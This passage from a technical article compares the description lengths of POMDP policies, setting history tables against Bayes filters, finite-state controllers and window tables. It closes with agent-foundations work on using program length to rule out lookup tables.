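The break-even horizon is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of code than the lengths are. A tenfold change in F, for example from choosing a different precision for the probabilities, shifts the break-even horizon by only three or four steps with two observations and by one step with ten.

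### The tiger problem in full

The tiger filter has 13 numbers, which take 104 bits at 8 bits each. The map needs two cutoffs per time step, one for each door, which add 16 bits per step. Over H steps, the whole policy takes 104 + 16H bits.

Two cutoffs are enough because opening a door resets the belief, so each door is best on a single interval of beliefs that extends to certainty. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, proves a similar result for problems with any number of states in which one action stops the run. If stopping is best at two beliefs, it is also best at their average. This is because the best achievable value is convex in the belief, so at the average belief it is at most the average of the two stopping values, and stopping there achieves exactly that average.

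The history table takes 202 bits at H = 7, compared with 216 for the belief-based policy. At H = 8, the table takes 405 bits and the belief-based policy takes 232, so the break-even horizon is 8.

This count treats the decoder as free. If Bayes' rule and the code that reads the cutoffs take 1,000 bits more than a program that looks up table entries, the break-even horizon moves only to 10. The following table shows other choices:

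| What counts towards the belief-based policy | Bits | Break-even horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoffs only, with the model already in the decoder | 16H | 6 |
| Model and cutoffs | 104 + 16H | 8 |
| Model, cutoffs and 1,000 bits of decoder | 1,104 + 16H | 10 |
| Model, cutoffs and 1,000,000 bits of decoder | 1,000,104 + 16H | 20 |

Even if we don't count the model's description length, the table is shorter for up to five steps, because listing so few actions takes less than 16 bits per step. The five-state counter, at 40 bits, is shorter than the table from H = 5 onward. Compressing the table by about 40% delays the break-even point by at most one step.

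### A model with 1,000 states

Larger models take more bits to write down, so the table stays shorter up to a longer horizon. With 1,000 hidden states, four actions and two observations, the filter has 4,000,999 numbers, nearly all of them transition probabilities. At 8 bits each, they take about 32.0 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A table entry takes 2 bits, so the table takes 16.8 million bits at H = 23 and 33.6 million at H = 24, where the filter alone becomes shorter.

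That leaves about 1.5 million bits for the map at H = 24. An alpha-vector with 1,000 components takes 8,002 bits, including its action, so the map can hold 193 of them, or eight per time step. A longer map moves the break-even horizon to 25 or beyond.

Eight bits may also be too few. Under the general bound on rounding errors, each number needs 23 bits at this horizon to guarantee a total loss of at most a tenth of the largest one-step reward. The filter then takes 92 million bits, and the break-even horizon rises to 26.

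Regularity in the model has a larger effect. If a 1,000-byte program can generate all the probabilities, as for a robot on a uniform grid, the filter becomes shorter than the table at H = 12. For a model of this size, the crossover could therefore be at 12 or 26, depending mainly on whether the transition matrices have a pattern. For an agent that takes ten actions, the table is shorter in both cases.

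### No observations

The break-even formula applies only with at least two possible observations. With only one, the table is a plan of H actions and takes H log₂|A| bits.

Here the agent has exactly one possible belief at each step, so a map from beliefs to actions is already the complete plan, and including the filter only makes the description longer. A belief-based policy can be shorter than the table only if a rule, such as a fixed cutoff or a planner, generates the actions.

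Such a rule can be far shorter than the plan. Bonet (2009) points out in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* that an optimal plan can be exponentially long in the number of states. Suppose an agent is on one of six circular tracks, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions, and doesn't know which. It starts one position past the track's only exit. It can move forward one position or try to leave, but trying to leave anywhere except at an exit traps it forever. To be certain of getting out, it has to keep moving until it would be at an exit whichever track it is on, which first happens after 30,029 moves. Listing the plan's actions one by one takes 30,030 bits, while listing the next state for each action in each of the 43 states takes only 516. Run-length coding also makes this plan very short, but it might not shorten a less repetitive one.

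An agent in any other POMDP can also follow a fixed plan by ignoring its observations. *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (2015) defines the open-loop solution as the sequence of H actions with the highest expected reward when no later choice depends on an observation. With four possible actions, this plan takes 2H bits, so it is almost always the shortest policy available, but it can earn less reward than a policy that uses observations.

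In the tiger problem, a fixed plan loses a lot of reward. Opening a door regardless of the growls has an expected reward of −45, so the best fixed plan is to listen every time, for −1 per step. The rule that opens a door once one side leads by two growls earns about 1.08 per step in the long run, so the total gap grows by about two points per step. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) addresses when this happens in general, since in some problems a fixed plan stays close to optimal.

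The agent can reduce the loss by computing a new fixed plan after every observation and carrying out only its first action. The 2015 work on robotic exploration cites a theorem that this always does at least as well as following the original plan. But the agent then needs the model, a filter and a planner, so the policy is no longer just the short list of actions.

### Observations the agent can predict or ignore

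Observations may have many possible values and still give the agent no information that it could not have predicted. *A proof of Ross's conjecture for two-site moving-target search* (2026) studies a target that moves at random between two sites. The agent searches one site at each step and stops when it finds the target. Each search can succeed or fail, but the agent has another decision to make only if all its earlier searches failed. Only one history can precede each decision, so the best policy for H searches can be written as a string of H site numbers, which takes H bits. The full table would have 2^H − 1 entries, nearly all of them for histories in which the search is already over.

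Five probabilities specify the filter for this problem: the target's chance of moving from each site, the agent's chance of finding it at each site if it is there, and the starting belief. At 8 bits each, they take 40 bits. If the map needs a separate 8-bit cutoff for every step, the belief-based policy is longer than the plan at every horizon. If one cutoff works for every step, the belief-based policy takes 48 bits in total and is shorter than the plan when H is at least 49.

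A fixed plan is also optimal if the agent knows the starting state and its actions have deterministic outcomes, as Kaelbling and colleagues note in their comparison of plan structures. This holds even if the observations are random. For example, a robot with perfectly reliable wheels might start from a known position and have a noisy camera with 1,000 possible readings. For ten decisions, its history table has about 10²⁷ entries. The robot can work out its position from its own moves, so it doesn't need the readings, and a fixed plan takes 20 bits if it has four actions to choose from at each decision.

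In other problems, the observations give the agent new information about the state, but never enough to change what it should do. A patient's temperature may help show which of two infections is present, but if the same antibiotic is the best treatment for both, the doctor doesn't need the temperature to choose it. The table's entries then depend only on the time step. A decoder that accepts both fixed plans and full tables needs one extra bit to tell them apart, but a fixed plan lists only one action per time step instead of one per history.

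Few realistic problems are this extreme, but the best action often depends on much less than the whole history. Cohen and Parmentier compared the best policies that use only the latest observation with the best policies that use the whole history, on a standard library of POMDPs. The gap was within 20% in 60% of the problems. A table for a policy that uses only the latest observation has at most |O| entries per time step, so it grows linearly with the horizon. The result doesn't cover the other 40% of problems, and a loss of up to 20% is large if the comparison requires the two policies to be equally good.

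### Uncertainty that ends

Bonet studies deterministic POMDPs, in which all the uncertainty is about the starting state. The outcome of every action is certain, and every observation follows from the state and the action. Bonet's examples include the game Mastermind and finding a counterfeit coin with a balance scale.

Under a fixed policy, each starting state then leads to exactly one sequence of observations. If there are n possible starting states, the agent can receive at most n different histories of any given length, however many observations exist. Each new observation can only narrow the set of starting states consistent with the history. Once one starting state remains, the agent knows the state from then on, and the rest of its policy is a fixed list of actions.

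Such a policy can be stored as a few plans, with exceptions that switch between them. The first plan covers all H steps. Each exception consists of a place in a plan and an observation. If the agent receives that observation there, it switches to a new plan for the remaining steps. At most n − 1 exceptions are necessary.

Suppose there are 20 states, any of which may be the starting state, with four actions, ten observations and H = 100. The full history table has about 10⁹⁹ entries. The plans together contain at most 1,981 actions, which take 3,962 bits at two bits each. The 19 exceptions take 15 bits each, so the total is at most 4,247 bits.

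The filter for this problem takes 872 bits: 400 for the next states, 320 for the observations and 152 for the starting belief. It lets the decoder compute where the histories branch, which saves the 285 bits for the exceptions, but the map must still list the actions. If no two histories lead to the same belief, the belief-based policy takes up to 4,834 bits and the table of plans is shorter. If many histories share beliefs, the filter can save more bits than it takes. For example, two robots that started in different rooms may both find that they are now at the same door, and one list of actions then serves for both.

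*A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (Schutz, You and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of model to a robot that crosses a forest along a network of paths, some of which may be blocked. The robot learns whether a path is open only when it reaches one end of it. Once it knows the state, it only has to find the shortest route. However, the number of starting states doubles with each uncertain path. Ten uncertain paths give 1,024 starting states, so a 100-step policy has at most 102,400 entries. With 40, the limit of one history per starting state is about a trillion, which is no longer much help, because the table can be enormous before the uncertainty ends.

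### Tables of likely histories

The histories omitted so far have been impossible or irrelevant. A table can also omit histories that are merely unlikely, but the policy then loses some reward.

Suppose an agent monitors a system with 1,000 hidden states, using the four actions and two observations from before. The observations are "normal" and "alarm", and for simplicity, alarms occur independently with probability 0.01 whatever the agent does. The agent receives 100 observations and makes 101 decisions. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible observation sequences, but only 5,051 of them contain at most two alarms, and these have a total probability of 92%. The 4,087,976 sequences with at most four alarms have a total probability of 99.7%.

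The table needs an entry for each decision along the way, not just the last one. Adding up the histories of every length with at most m alarms gives

M = C(101, 1) + C(101, 2) + ... + C(101, m + 1)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n.

| Alarms allowed | Full sequences covered | Their probability | Table entries | Bits for the actions | Most reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
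| Up to 2 | 5,051 | 92.1% | 171,801 | 344,000 | 2.32 |
| Up to 3 | 166,751 | 98.2% | 4,254,726 | 8.5 million | 0.42 |
| Up to 4 | 4,087,976 | 99.7% | 83,463,471 | 167 million | 0.065 |

The last column assumes that each action earns between 0 and 1, so the most the agent could earn is 101.

The decoder also has to know which histories the table covers. Here a simple rule defines them, so the description only has to state m, and the decoder can number the histories itself. If there is no such rule, the keys take more space, but not as much as writing every history out. A history is at least as probable as any of its continuations, so a table of all histories above some probability also contains their beginnings. It therefore forms a tree, and each entry needs only |O| extra bits to mark which observations lead to another entry. With one default action for everything else, the total is about

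M(log₂|A| + |O|) + log₂|A|

bits. For the smallest table above, this comes to 687,000 bits instead of 344,000.

We can bound the lost reward by comparing the agent with one that has the full table. Both act identically until the history leaves the smaller table. From then on, the agent with the smaller table takes the default action and loses at most R per decision, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. The loss is therefore at most R times the expected number of decisions after that point. If the agent has probability δ of ever leaving the table, this is at most δRH. For the smallest table, δRH is about 8 points, while the first bound is 2.32 because a third alarm usually comes late, when few decisions remain.

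These bounds are small because every reward is between 0 and 1. Losses can be much larger in a real alarm system, since something important usually depends on the alarms. If a third alarm means a fire, and ignoring it reduces the reward by 1,000 points, the smallest table loses about 79 points on average unless its default action also deals with fires. The designer of a table for such a system should choose histories by how much reward depends on them as well as by their probability.

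Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) use this idea in a planning algorithm, *DESPOT*. It samples K scenarios, each of which fixes a starting state and the later chance events, and considers only histories that occur in at least one of them, so a policy has at most K histories of each length. If the agent receives any other observation, it switches to a default policy for the rest of the run. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty λ for every entry, so it keeps a branch only if the extra reward outweighs the added penalty. Ye and colleagues prove that if a small near-optimal policy tree exists, the algorithm can find a near-optimal policy using a number of scenarios that grows only slightly faster than the tree's size. In their experiments, 500 scenarios worked well for some very large problems. However, their agent replans after every step, so its complete policy is not a single tree of this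 kind.

For the monitoring agent, the filter takes 32 million bits. The tables for up to two or three alarms are shorter, and the table for up to four is more than five times as long. With only two hidden states, the filter would take 136 bits, and three cutoffs per step would bring the total to 2,560 bits. All three tables are much longer than that. When events are rare, the table becomes small enough to store, but it is shorter than the belief-based policy only if the model is large.

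### Entropy and the number of likely histories

A common estimate of how many histories matter uses the entropy rate h, the average number of bits of new information in each observation. For independent signals with alarm probability p,

h = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

which is 0.081 bits for p = 0.01. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) shows that long sequences can for most purposes be treated as if there were only 2^(hn) of them, all equally likely, where n is the number of signals. For a long horizon, n is nearly H, so the estimate is 2^(hH).

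For 100 signals, this gives about 270 sequences, but the 270 most likely sequences have a total probability of only 74%. Covering 92% of the probability takes about 19 times as many sequences, and covering 99.7% takes 15,000 times as many.

Shannon's theorem is still correct, because it concerns the limit of very long sequences. It says that the logarithm of the number of sequences, divided by n, approaches h for any fixed coverage strictly between 0 and 100%. A correction that grows more slowly than n disappears from this limit, but at n = 100 it can be larger than the main term. Kontoyiannis and Verdú (2012), in *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths*, give the correction for independent signals. To leave out a probability of only ε, the logarithm of the number of sequences has to be about

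nh + σ√n · Q⁻¹(ε) − ½ log₂ n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the information in one signal, log₂(1/probability), and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the information in a whole sequence is a sum of n independent terms, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem.

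For the alarms, σ is 0.66, about eight times h, because an ordinary signal carries almost no information and an alarm carries 6.6 bits. At 92% coverage, the three terms are 8.1, 9.3 and −3.3, for a total of 14 bits, while the true value is log₂ 5,051, or 12.3. At 99.7%, the formula gives 22.6 and the true value is 22.0. Some error is expected because the formula is accurate only up to a constant and the number of alarms, which averages one, is far from normally distributed. At 10,000 signals and 92% coverage, the middle term is still 11% of the first.

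Low entropy slows the table's growth, but the growth remains exponential. At 0.081 bits per signal, the number of likely histories eventually doubles about every 12 steps instead of every step. If the table includes only histories with at most three alarms, the number of entries grows as the fourth power of the horizon. This table is shorter than the 32-million-bit filter for all horizons up to 140, while the full table is shorter only up to 23. But the average number of alarms rises in proportion to the horizon, so the probability covered by the three-alarm table falls from 95% at H = 141 to about 1% at H = 1,001. To keep the coverage constant, the limit has to rise with the horizon, and the number of entries then grows exponentially.

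If the total entropy of the observations stays below some fixed E however long the agent acts, the number of likely histories stays bounded. The information in a history averages at most E bits, so it exceeds E/ε bits with probability at most ε. Each remaining history has probability at least 2^(−E/ε), so there are at most 2^(E/ε) of them. A table of likely histories then has at most H · 2^(E/ε) entries, which is linear in H.

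Deterministic POMDPs meet this condition, because the observations can't contain more information than the starting state. With 20 possible starts, E is at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Another example is a machine that breaks permanently with probability 0.001 per step, while the agent can always see whether it works. Only the time of the breakdown is uncertain, and its entropy is 11.4 bits even over an unlimited run. For any length, about 3,000 histories are enough to cover 95% of the probability. If someone repairs the machine after each breakdown, the time of the next one is uncertain again, so the total entropy has no limit and the exponential growth returns.

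## Encodings between the table and the filter

A history table keeps every observation sequence separate, while a filter merges sequences that lead to the same belief. A policy can also merge histories after which it will act the same way, or discard old observations. Neither method requires the agent to have a model of the environment.

### Merging histories that lead to the same behaviour

Two histories can share a memory state if the policy acts identically after both, whatever observations follow. Merging all such histories turns the table into a finite-state controller, in which each memory state has an action and one pointer per observation to the next memory state. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim et al., 1999) calls this structure a policy graph. A history table is a tree-shaped policy graph. A finite graph can store information about an event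 indefinitely, but only for a limited number of events.

Merging histories is easy when the table is complete. An algorithm works backwards from the last decision and merges two histories of the same length if they have the same action and each observation leads them to histories that have already been merged with each other. If the policy is belief-based, histories with the same belief at the same time step always merge. Histories with different beliefs also merge if the difference never affects an action, so a controller can have far fewer states than there are beliefs.

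With M memory states, a controller takes about

M(|O| log₂ M + log₂|A|)

bits, because each of the |O| pointers has to name one of M states. Its working memory is only log₂ M bits. A controller with B bits of memory can therefore need 2^B(|O|B + log₂|A|) bits of description, which more than doubles with each extra bit of memory. With two observations and three actions, 10 bits of memory correspond to 22,103 bits of description and 20 bits to 43.6 million.

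A memory state takes many more bits than a table entry because it stores pointers as well as an action. For the ten-step tiger problem, a controller is shorter than the 1,622-bit table only if merging reduces the 1,023 histories to at most 107 states.

A slightly shorter code is possible because, as Meuleau and colleagues point out, a controller's M nodes can be numbered in M! ways without changing the policy. They use this fact to avoid searching the same graph repeatedly. A code that fixes the numbering saves up to about log₂(M!) bits, or roughly one pointer per node when M is large. Meuleau and colleagues also prove that finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard.

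### The tiger counter

The five-state counter for the tiger rule with a lead of two takes 40 bits if each action and pointer has its own field. The formula above gives 31.1 bits, so packing the fields together reduces the total to 32, plus a few bits to encode the number of states.

The agent adds one for a growl from the left, subtracts one for a growl from the right, and returns to zero after opening a door. This description doesn't include the sensor's accuracy of 0.85. A designer needs the accuracy only to choose the cutoff of two, and a rough value is enough, because two is the smallest lead that makes the agent at least 90% sure where the tiger is for any accuracy of at least 75% but below 90%.

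A counter can also reproduce the exactly optimal finite-horizon policy, which changes with the time remaining. If the decoder contains the counting rule, the description only needs to include, for each step, the smallest lead that justifies opening a door, or a marker if no lead does. For H = 20, this takes 5 bits per step, or 100 bits in total, compared with 424 bits for the filter and its cutoffs.

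The lead is not enough for the restless tiger, whose belief depends on the order of the growls.

### One policy or every policy

How far histories can be merged depends on whether the resulting encoding must serve one policy or many. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) merges two growl sequences only if every controller in a chosen family would then face the same probabilities of future growls. The name comes from a theorem about finite automata, which merges two strings when no continuation distinguishes them.

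There are 2,047 sequences of up to ten tiger growls, counting the empty one. If the family contains only controllers that always repeat a single action, these sequences merge into 56 classes. Growls carry information only if the agent listens, and then only the lead (left growls minus right growls) matters. Sequences of t growls have t + 1 possible leads, which gives 55 classes for lengths zero to nine. All sequences of ten growls form one more class, because there is nothing left to predict after them.

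If the family contains every fixed schedule of actions, there are 1,024 classes, and only the full-length sequences merge. Two shorter sequences are separated by a schedule that opens a door just before the last growl on which they differ and only listens afterwards. The growls before the door opens then give no information about the tiger's current position, and the remaining growls give different leads.

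Nixon's histories contain growls but not actions, so one sequence can mean different things under different schedules. Fixing a single known policy removes this ambiguity, so five states are enough for the rule with a lead of two. Planning with the merged version was also slower, taking about 20 minutes with ten growls, compared with about one second with the original histories.

### Learning a controller from a table

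For most problems nobody knows a counter in advance, but a program can look for one in an existing policy. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, adapt L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking questions about its behaviour. Their program works as follows:

1. It builds a grid with histories as rows and possible continuations as columns. Each cell contains the action that the policy takes after that history and continuation.
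2. It treats rows with identical cells as one memory state and builds a controller from them.
3. It compares the controller with the original policy. If they disagree after some history, it adds columns taken from that history and repeats the process.
4. Once they agree, it merges further states that differ only after impossible observation sequences.

The policies come from Storm, a program that explores the beliefs an agent can reach up to some depth and uses simple precomputed strategies beyond it. The learned controller can copy these strategies exactly, or the program can treat their actions as free choices and merge more states.

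| Benchmark | States before | Exact copy | With free choices | Result before | Result with free choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hallway2 | 4,517 | 16 | 12 | reward 0.05 | 0.06 |
| query-s3 | 124 | 16 | 8 | reward 415.66 | 345.91 |
| refuel-20 | 46 | 4 | 3 | success 14% | 23% |
| problem-storm-extended | 64 | 61 | 1 | cost 3,009 | 98 |

The "before" column counts the belief states under Storm's policy. Histories with equal beliefs are already merged in that count, so a literal history table would be larger.

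In hallway2, a robot has 1,500 possible states, 20 observations and about five actions. These controllers choose actions using the newest observation as well as the memory state, so a controller with M memory states has a description length of M|O|(log₂ M + log₂|A|) bits, or about 2,000 bits for 16 states. A full transition model would contain about 11 million numbers. But the 16-state controller's reward of 0.05 is poor. Filling the gaps by picking at random among actions the controller already uses for the same observation raises the reward to 0.16 with 17 states. The 16-state result therefore doesn't show how many states a good hallway2 policy needs.

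In the last row of the table, reproducing Storm's policy exactly takes 61 states, mostly to preserve choices that make the policy worse, while a one-state controller performs far better. For a drone benchmark with 3,217 belief states, the compression program found no controller within an hour, but a different tool that searches directly for small controllers found a better policy with one state.

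Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, do not need a complete policy at the start. Their program queries a planner for an action only when it needs one for a particular history. The model checker Storm then checks whether the resulting controller stays safe with at least the required probability. If not, Storm returns a set of failing runs, and the program searches for a point where the controller and the planner disagree. The program always finishes if the planner's own policy meets the requirement with some margin and a finite controller can represent that policy.

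One benchmark is a game in which the agent draws cards from a deck of four cards, one of them duplicated, and has to guess which is the duplicate. Storm's policy covers 2,526 beliefs, and the learned controller has 108 states. The controller may not take fewer bits, however. With 12 observations, its pointers alone take up to 8,754 bits, while a list of actions for all 2,526 beliefs takes 7,578 at three bits each. The decoder needs the model to use the list but not to use the controller. With five cards there are 19,603 beliefs, and the program found no controller in ten minutes.

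Another benchmark requires a robot to go right 50 times and then down. The learned controller has 53 states because it uses a separate state to count each step. A program with a loop would describe the same policy in a few dozen bits. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that the method works poorly when there are many possible observations, because its grid needs a column for each.

### Window tables

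A window table chooses actions using only the last L actions and observations. It is a controller whose pointers require no bits, because the decoder updates the window by dropping the oldest step and adding the newest. Each entry is again a single action, and there are up to (|A||O|)^L entries per time step, however long the agent acts.

The key has to include past actions even for a deterministic policy. An agent with the full observation history can reconstruct its actions from the start, but a window begins in the middle of a run and may not contain enough information to do so. Two tiger growls from the left mean a lead of two if the agent listened both times, but a lead of only one if it opened a door just before the first growl. In *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, Kim (2026) states the general result that in some systems, no window of observations alone determines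 the belief.

For the tiger rule, only the growls in the window since the last opened door matter. While the agent listens, each pair of growls returns the lead to zero with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so the agent is still listening after ten growls with probability 0.255⁵, or about 0.1%. Under this rule, only 187 sequences of at most ten growls can occur before a door opens, so a table for them takes 297 bits.

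That is about nine times the length of the counter, and it still isn't an exact copy. If the growls alternate for long enough, the lead may be 0 or 1 depending on growls that have left the window. A longer window makes this rarer, but it can still happen on an unlimited run.

Kutay and colleagues prove a similar gap for equal amounts of memory. In their example, the agent guesses a hidden bit from noisy readings, and the bit can stay the same for up to seven steps. With three bits of memory, the agent can store how many of the previous readings were 1, which is enough to guess optimally. If it instead stores the last three readings, it cannot distinguish 0000001 from 1110001 when the last digit arrives, even though the best guess is 0 after the first and 1 after the second.

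Sinha and Mahajan give a general condition under which a memory loses no reward. The memory's current state must determine, for each action, the expected reward and the probability of each next memory state. A finite window of recent history usually doesn't meet this condition, so the question is how much reward it loses.

### When a window is enough

Golowich and colleagues show that the loss is small if the observations are informative enough. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs, the distance between the observation distributions they predict is at least γ times the distance between the beliefs, where distance is again the sum of absolute differences.

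A γ of 1 means that the observations preserve all differences between beliefs, and a γ of 0 means that some different beliefs give the same observation probabilities. Listening in the tiger problem has γ = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 0.5. A positive γ requires at least as many possible observations as states, so these window tables are guaranteed to work only where each extra step multiplies their size by at least the number of states.

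Suppose one filter starts from the correct belief and another starts from a uniform one. If they still disagree, γ-observability means that they predict different observations, and on average the actual observations pull the wrong filter towards the right one. Golowich and colleagues prove that this happens exponentially fast under any policy and any transition probabilities. They summarize the result as an expected distance after t steps of at most

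|S|(1 − γ⁴)^t

An earlier analysis under the same assumption gave only polynomial decay, which would require a window that grows polynomially with the horizon.

The summary can't be exactly right for very accurate sensors. Suppose the tiger never moves and 95% of growls come from the correct side, so γ = 0.9. One filter starts with probability 1 on the true side, and the other starts with 0.5. After 20 growls, the expected distance between them is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 12 times the formula's limit. The precise bound must therefore contain a less favourable constant. The windows calculated here use the formula as written, so the actual guarantee needs longer windows.

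To get from beliefs to rewards, let the agent compute a belief from the window alone, starting from a uniform distribution, and take the action that is optimal there. With n actions left and rewards between 0 and R, an error of δ in the belief costs at most nRδ, as for the maps that store only some alpha-vectors. Adding this up over all steps shows that a total loss of at most ε requires

L = ln(R|S|H(H + 1)/(2ε)) / ln(1/(1 − γ⁴))

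steps, which is of order log(|S|H/ε)/γ⁴ for fixed R. For a fixed γ, the table has at most H(|A||O|)^L entries, which is quasi-polynomial, so the general limit on descriptions of that length doesn't apply to these POMDPs.

The constants are very large in practice. Take the earlier POMDP with ten states, ten observations, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and allow a total loss of 0.1:

| γ | Window for H = 100 | Window for H = 1,000 | Entries per time step at H = 1,000 |
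| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 48 | 65 | about 10⁹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 204 | 275 | about 10⁴⁰⁶ |
| 0.1 | about 131,000 | about 177,000 | No saving over the full history |

With γ = 0.5, the window is longer than the whole history for horizons below about 230. At H = 1,000, the history table has about 10⁹⁹⁹ entries. A window of 275 steps makes the table far smaller, but it is still too large to store. The filter for the same horizon and loss takes 15,372 bits, not counting the map.

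Most of this length comes from the theorem's generality. Suppose the state never changes for the sensor with γ = 0.5 and ten states. If one filter knows the state and the other starts from a uniform belief, a direct calculation shows that 22 observations bring the expected distance between them below 0.01, while the formula requires 108. Golowich and colleagues also prove that on the order of log²(1/ε)/γ² steps are enough to bring the expected distance down to ε, up to factors that depend on the number of states. This bound is better when γ is small, and they show that its dependence on γ is the best possible.

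Movement in the environment can shorten the window further. For the restless tiger, each update shrinks the gap between two beliefs to less than 40% of its previous size, so five growls are enough to find the probability of tiger-left to within about 0.005. A table for up to five growls since the last opened door has 63 entries per time step. The formula, which ignores the tiger's movement, requires 20 growls for the same accuracy on average, and therefore a table with about two million entries.

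Kim assumes this kind of forgetting instead of deriving it from the sensor. If the influence of the starting belief shrinks by a factor ρ per step on average, the error from cutting off the history shrinks by the same factor with each step added to the window, and the error in expected cost is at most proportional to this truncation error. The basic comparison keeps the actions fixed and replaces only the belief used to calculate the cost, so it doesn't directly measure how an agent would perform if it acted on the window. Kim then extends the comparison to a bound on the best achievable cost. The work concerns continuous states, and in tests on linear systems with Gaussian noise the error fell roughly exponentially with the window's length.

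### The least memory that will do

These results show how much memory is enough. Kutay and colleagues also give a lower bound on the reward lost by any controller with B bits of memory. They look for a set of beliefs that share the same newest observation but require different actions. If a wrong action at these beliefs loses at least η, the controller's loss is at least η times the probability of reaching such a belief, times a factor for how much the memory leaves undecided. Discounting reduces the bound for later steps.

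The general version of this factor comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately a label can be guessed from incomplete information. The factor is zero whenever the memory leaves at most one bit of uncertainty about the right action. The tiger problem has only three actions, so one bit of memory is enough to make the bound zero, although the rule with a lead of two needs more than that to carry out.

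The bound is much stronger in problems with many actions. In one example, an object moves around a ring of K cells, and the agent earns 1 for each correct guess of its position. With probability q, the sensor reports the position. Otherwise it reports only the latest movement, which is useless unless the agent remembers where the object was. For any given movement report, an agent with 2^B memory states can make at most 2^B different guesses, and all K positions are equally likely. It is therefore right with probability at most 2^B/K, and from the second step onwards it loses at least

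(1 − q)(1 − 2^B/K)

per step compared with an agent that remembers everything. If the sensor never fails and 2^B divides K, some controller achieves exactly this. With K = 64 and q = 0.1, three bits of memory lose 0.79 points per step, five bits lose 0.45, and six bits lose nothing.

This is a limit on working memory. It also limits how short a literal list of states can be, but it implies little about the shortest description, because a program can generate that list. Suppose the object moves by at most one cell per step. A literal list for the six-bit controller has one entry for each pairing of 64 memory states with 67 possible observations. Each entry uses six bits for the action and six for the next state, so the list takes 51,456 bits. The rule is to store any reported position and otherwise add the reported movement, which takes one short line of code.

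Kutay and colleagues also propose a design, RECAP, that keeps at most 2^B representative beliefs and stores only the index of the current one. When an observation arrives, the controller updates the stored belief by a slightly smoothed version of Bayes' rule and gets an action from a planner. It then predicts the next belief and rounds it to the nearest representative. The program chooses the representatives from simulated runs, scoring them half on the reward lost through wrong actions and half on how closely they match the beliefs that occur.

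The controller's action and next stored number depend only on its current stored number and the newest observation. The designer can therefore compute every case in advance, and the controller can run without the model or the planner. With 4 bits of memory, 12 observations and 4 actions, the resulting list takes 1,152 bits.

With 2 to 4 bits of memory, RECAP had the best average score, or tied for it, on nine of 11 benchmarks against six other methods with the same memory. On the shuttle problem, RECAP with 3 bits scored 32.94, matching a planner with the exact belief, while a window of recent observations scored 0. On a 4 × 4 grid, RECAP with 4 bits scored 3.71 out of 3.73, and the next best method scored 1.48. On a larger grid, 4x5x2, RECAP with 4 bits scored 0.60 and no other method with the same memory exceeded 0.10, but the planner with the exact belief scored 2.08.

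## Using program length to rule out a lookup table

The comparisons so far start from the form of a policy and work out its length. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, also want to reason in the other direction and infer something about how a program works inside from its behavior and length.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) asks when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Agent-like behaviour means steering many different environments towards particular outcomes. In Altair's working hypothesis, agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that learns from observations by roughly Bayesian inference, a module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of the agent's values. A Bayes filter with a planner and a reward function fits this description well.

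Altair proposes running every policy in a large class in a diverse set of environments for t steps and discarding those that perform badly. The hope is that the remaining policies have increasingly agent-like structure as t grows and the performance requirement becomes stricter. This is not yet a conjecture, because neither "structure" nor "performance" has an exact definition.

History tables are a problem for the proposal because, for any policy that performs well, some table behaves identically without containing a model or a planner. Altair therefore caps a policy's description length at n bits. A table needs a row for every observation sequence, so as t grows, a fixed cap eventually excludes every complete table written out row by row.

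If the cap n is too low, it excludes the agents as well, so Altair requires n to be at least the length of an ideal agent. A cap that high can also admit lookup tables when the horizon is short. For the earlier problem with 1,000 states and four actions, a cap that admits the 32-million-bit filter also admits every history table for up to 23 steps. Altair calls a table "in some sense the longest description" of a behaviour, which isn't true at horizons this short.

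Philosophers arrived at a similar condition through a thought experiment. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type in any conversation of up to an hour. The machine only looks up its replies, but it would pass an hour-long Turing test, which checks whether a judge can tell a machine's written replies from a person's. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) considers also requiring that the machine's storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber argues that this requirement amounts to a ban on memorization.

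### The smallest table that stores its inputs

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) turns a length cap into a numerical test. Suppose we know a program's length but not its contents, and we can give it inputs and read its outputs. If it is a table, it has to store every input it answers correctly, together with the output. If even the smallest such table would be longer than the program, the program is not a table.

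Let the table have m cells, half for inputs and half for outputs. The i-th distinct string appears in nᵢ cells and has a codeword of lᵢ bits, so the table takes Σ nᵢlᵢ bits. The program has to know where each codeword ends, which means that the lengths must satisfy Kraft's inequality, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. If the sum were below 1, some codeword could be shorter, so at the minimum it equals 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers then shows that nᵢ must be proportional to 2^(−lᵢ). Since the nᵢ add up to m, the constant of proportionality is m, which gives

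lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ)

L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ)

A string that fills half the cells gets a one-bit codeword, and a string that appears only once gets a codeword of log₂ m bits. L doesn't include the code that searches the table and decodes the codewords.
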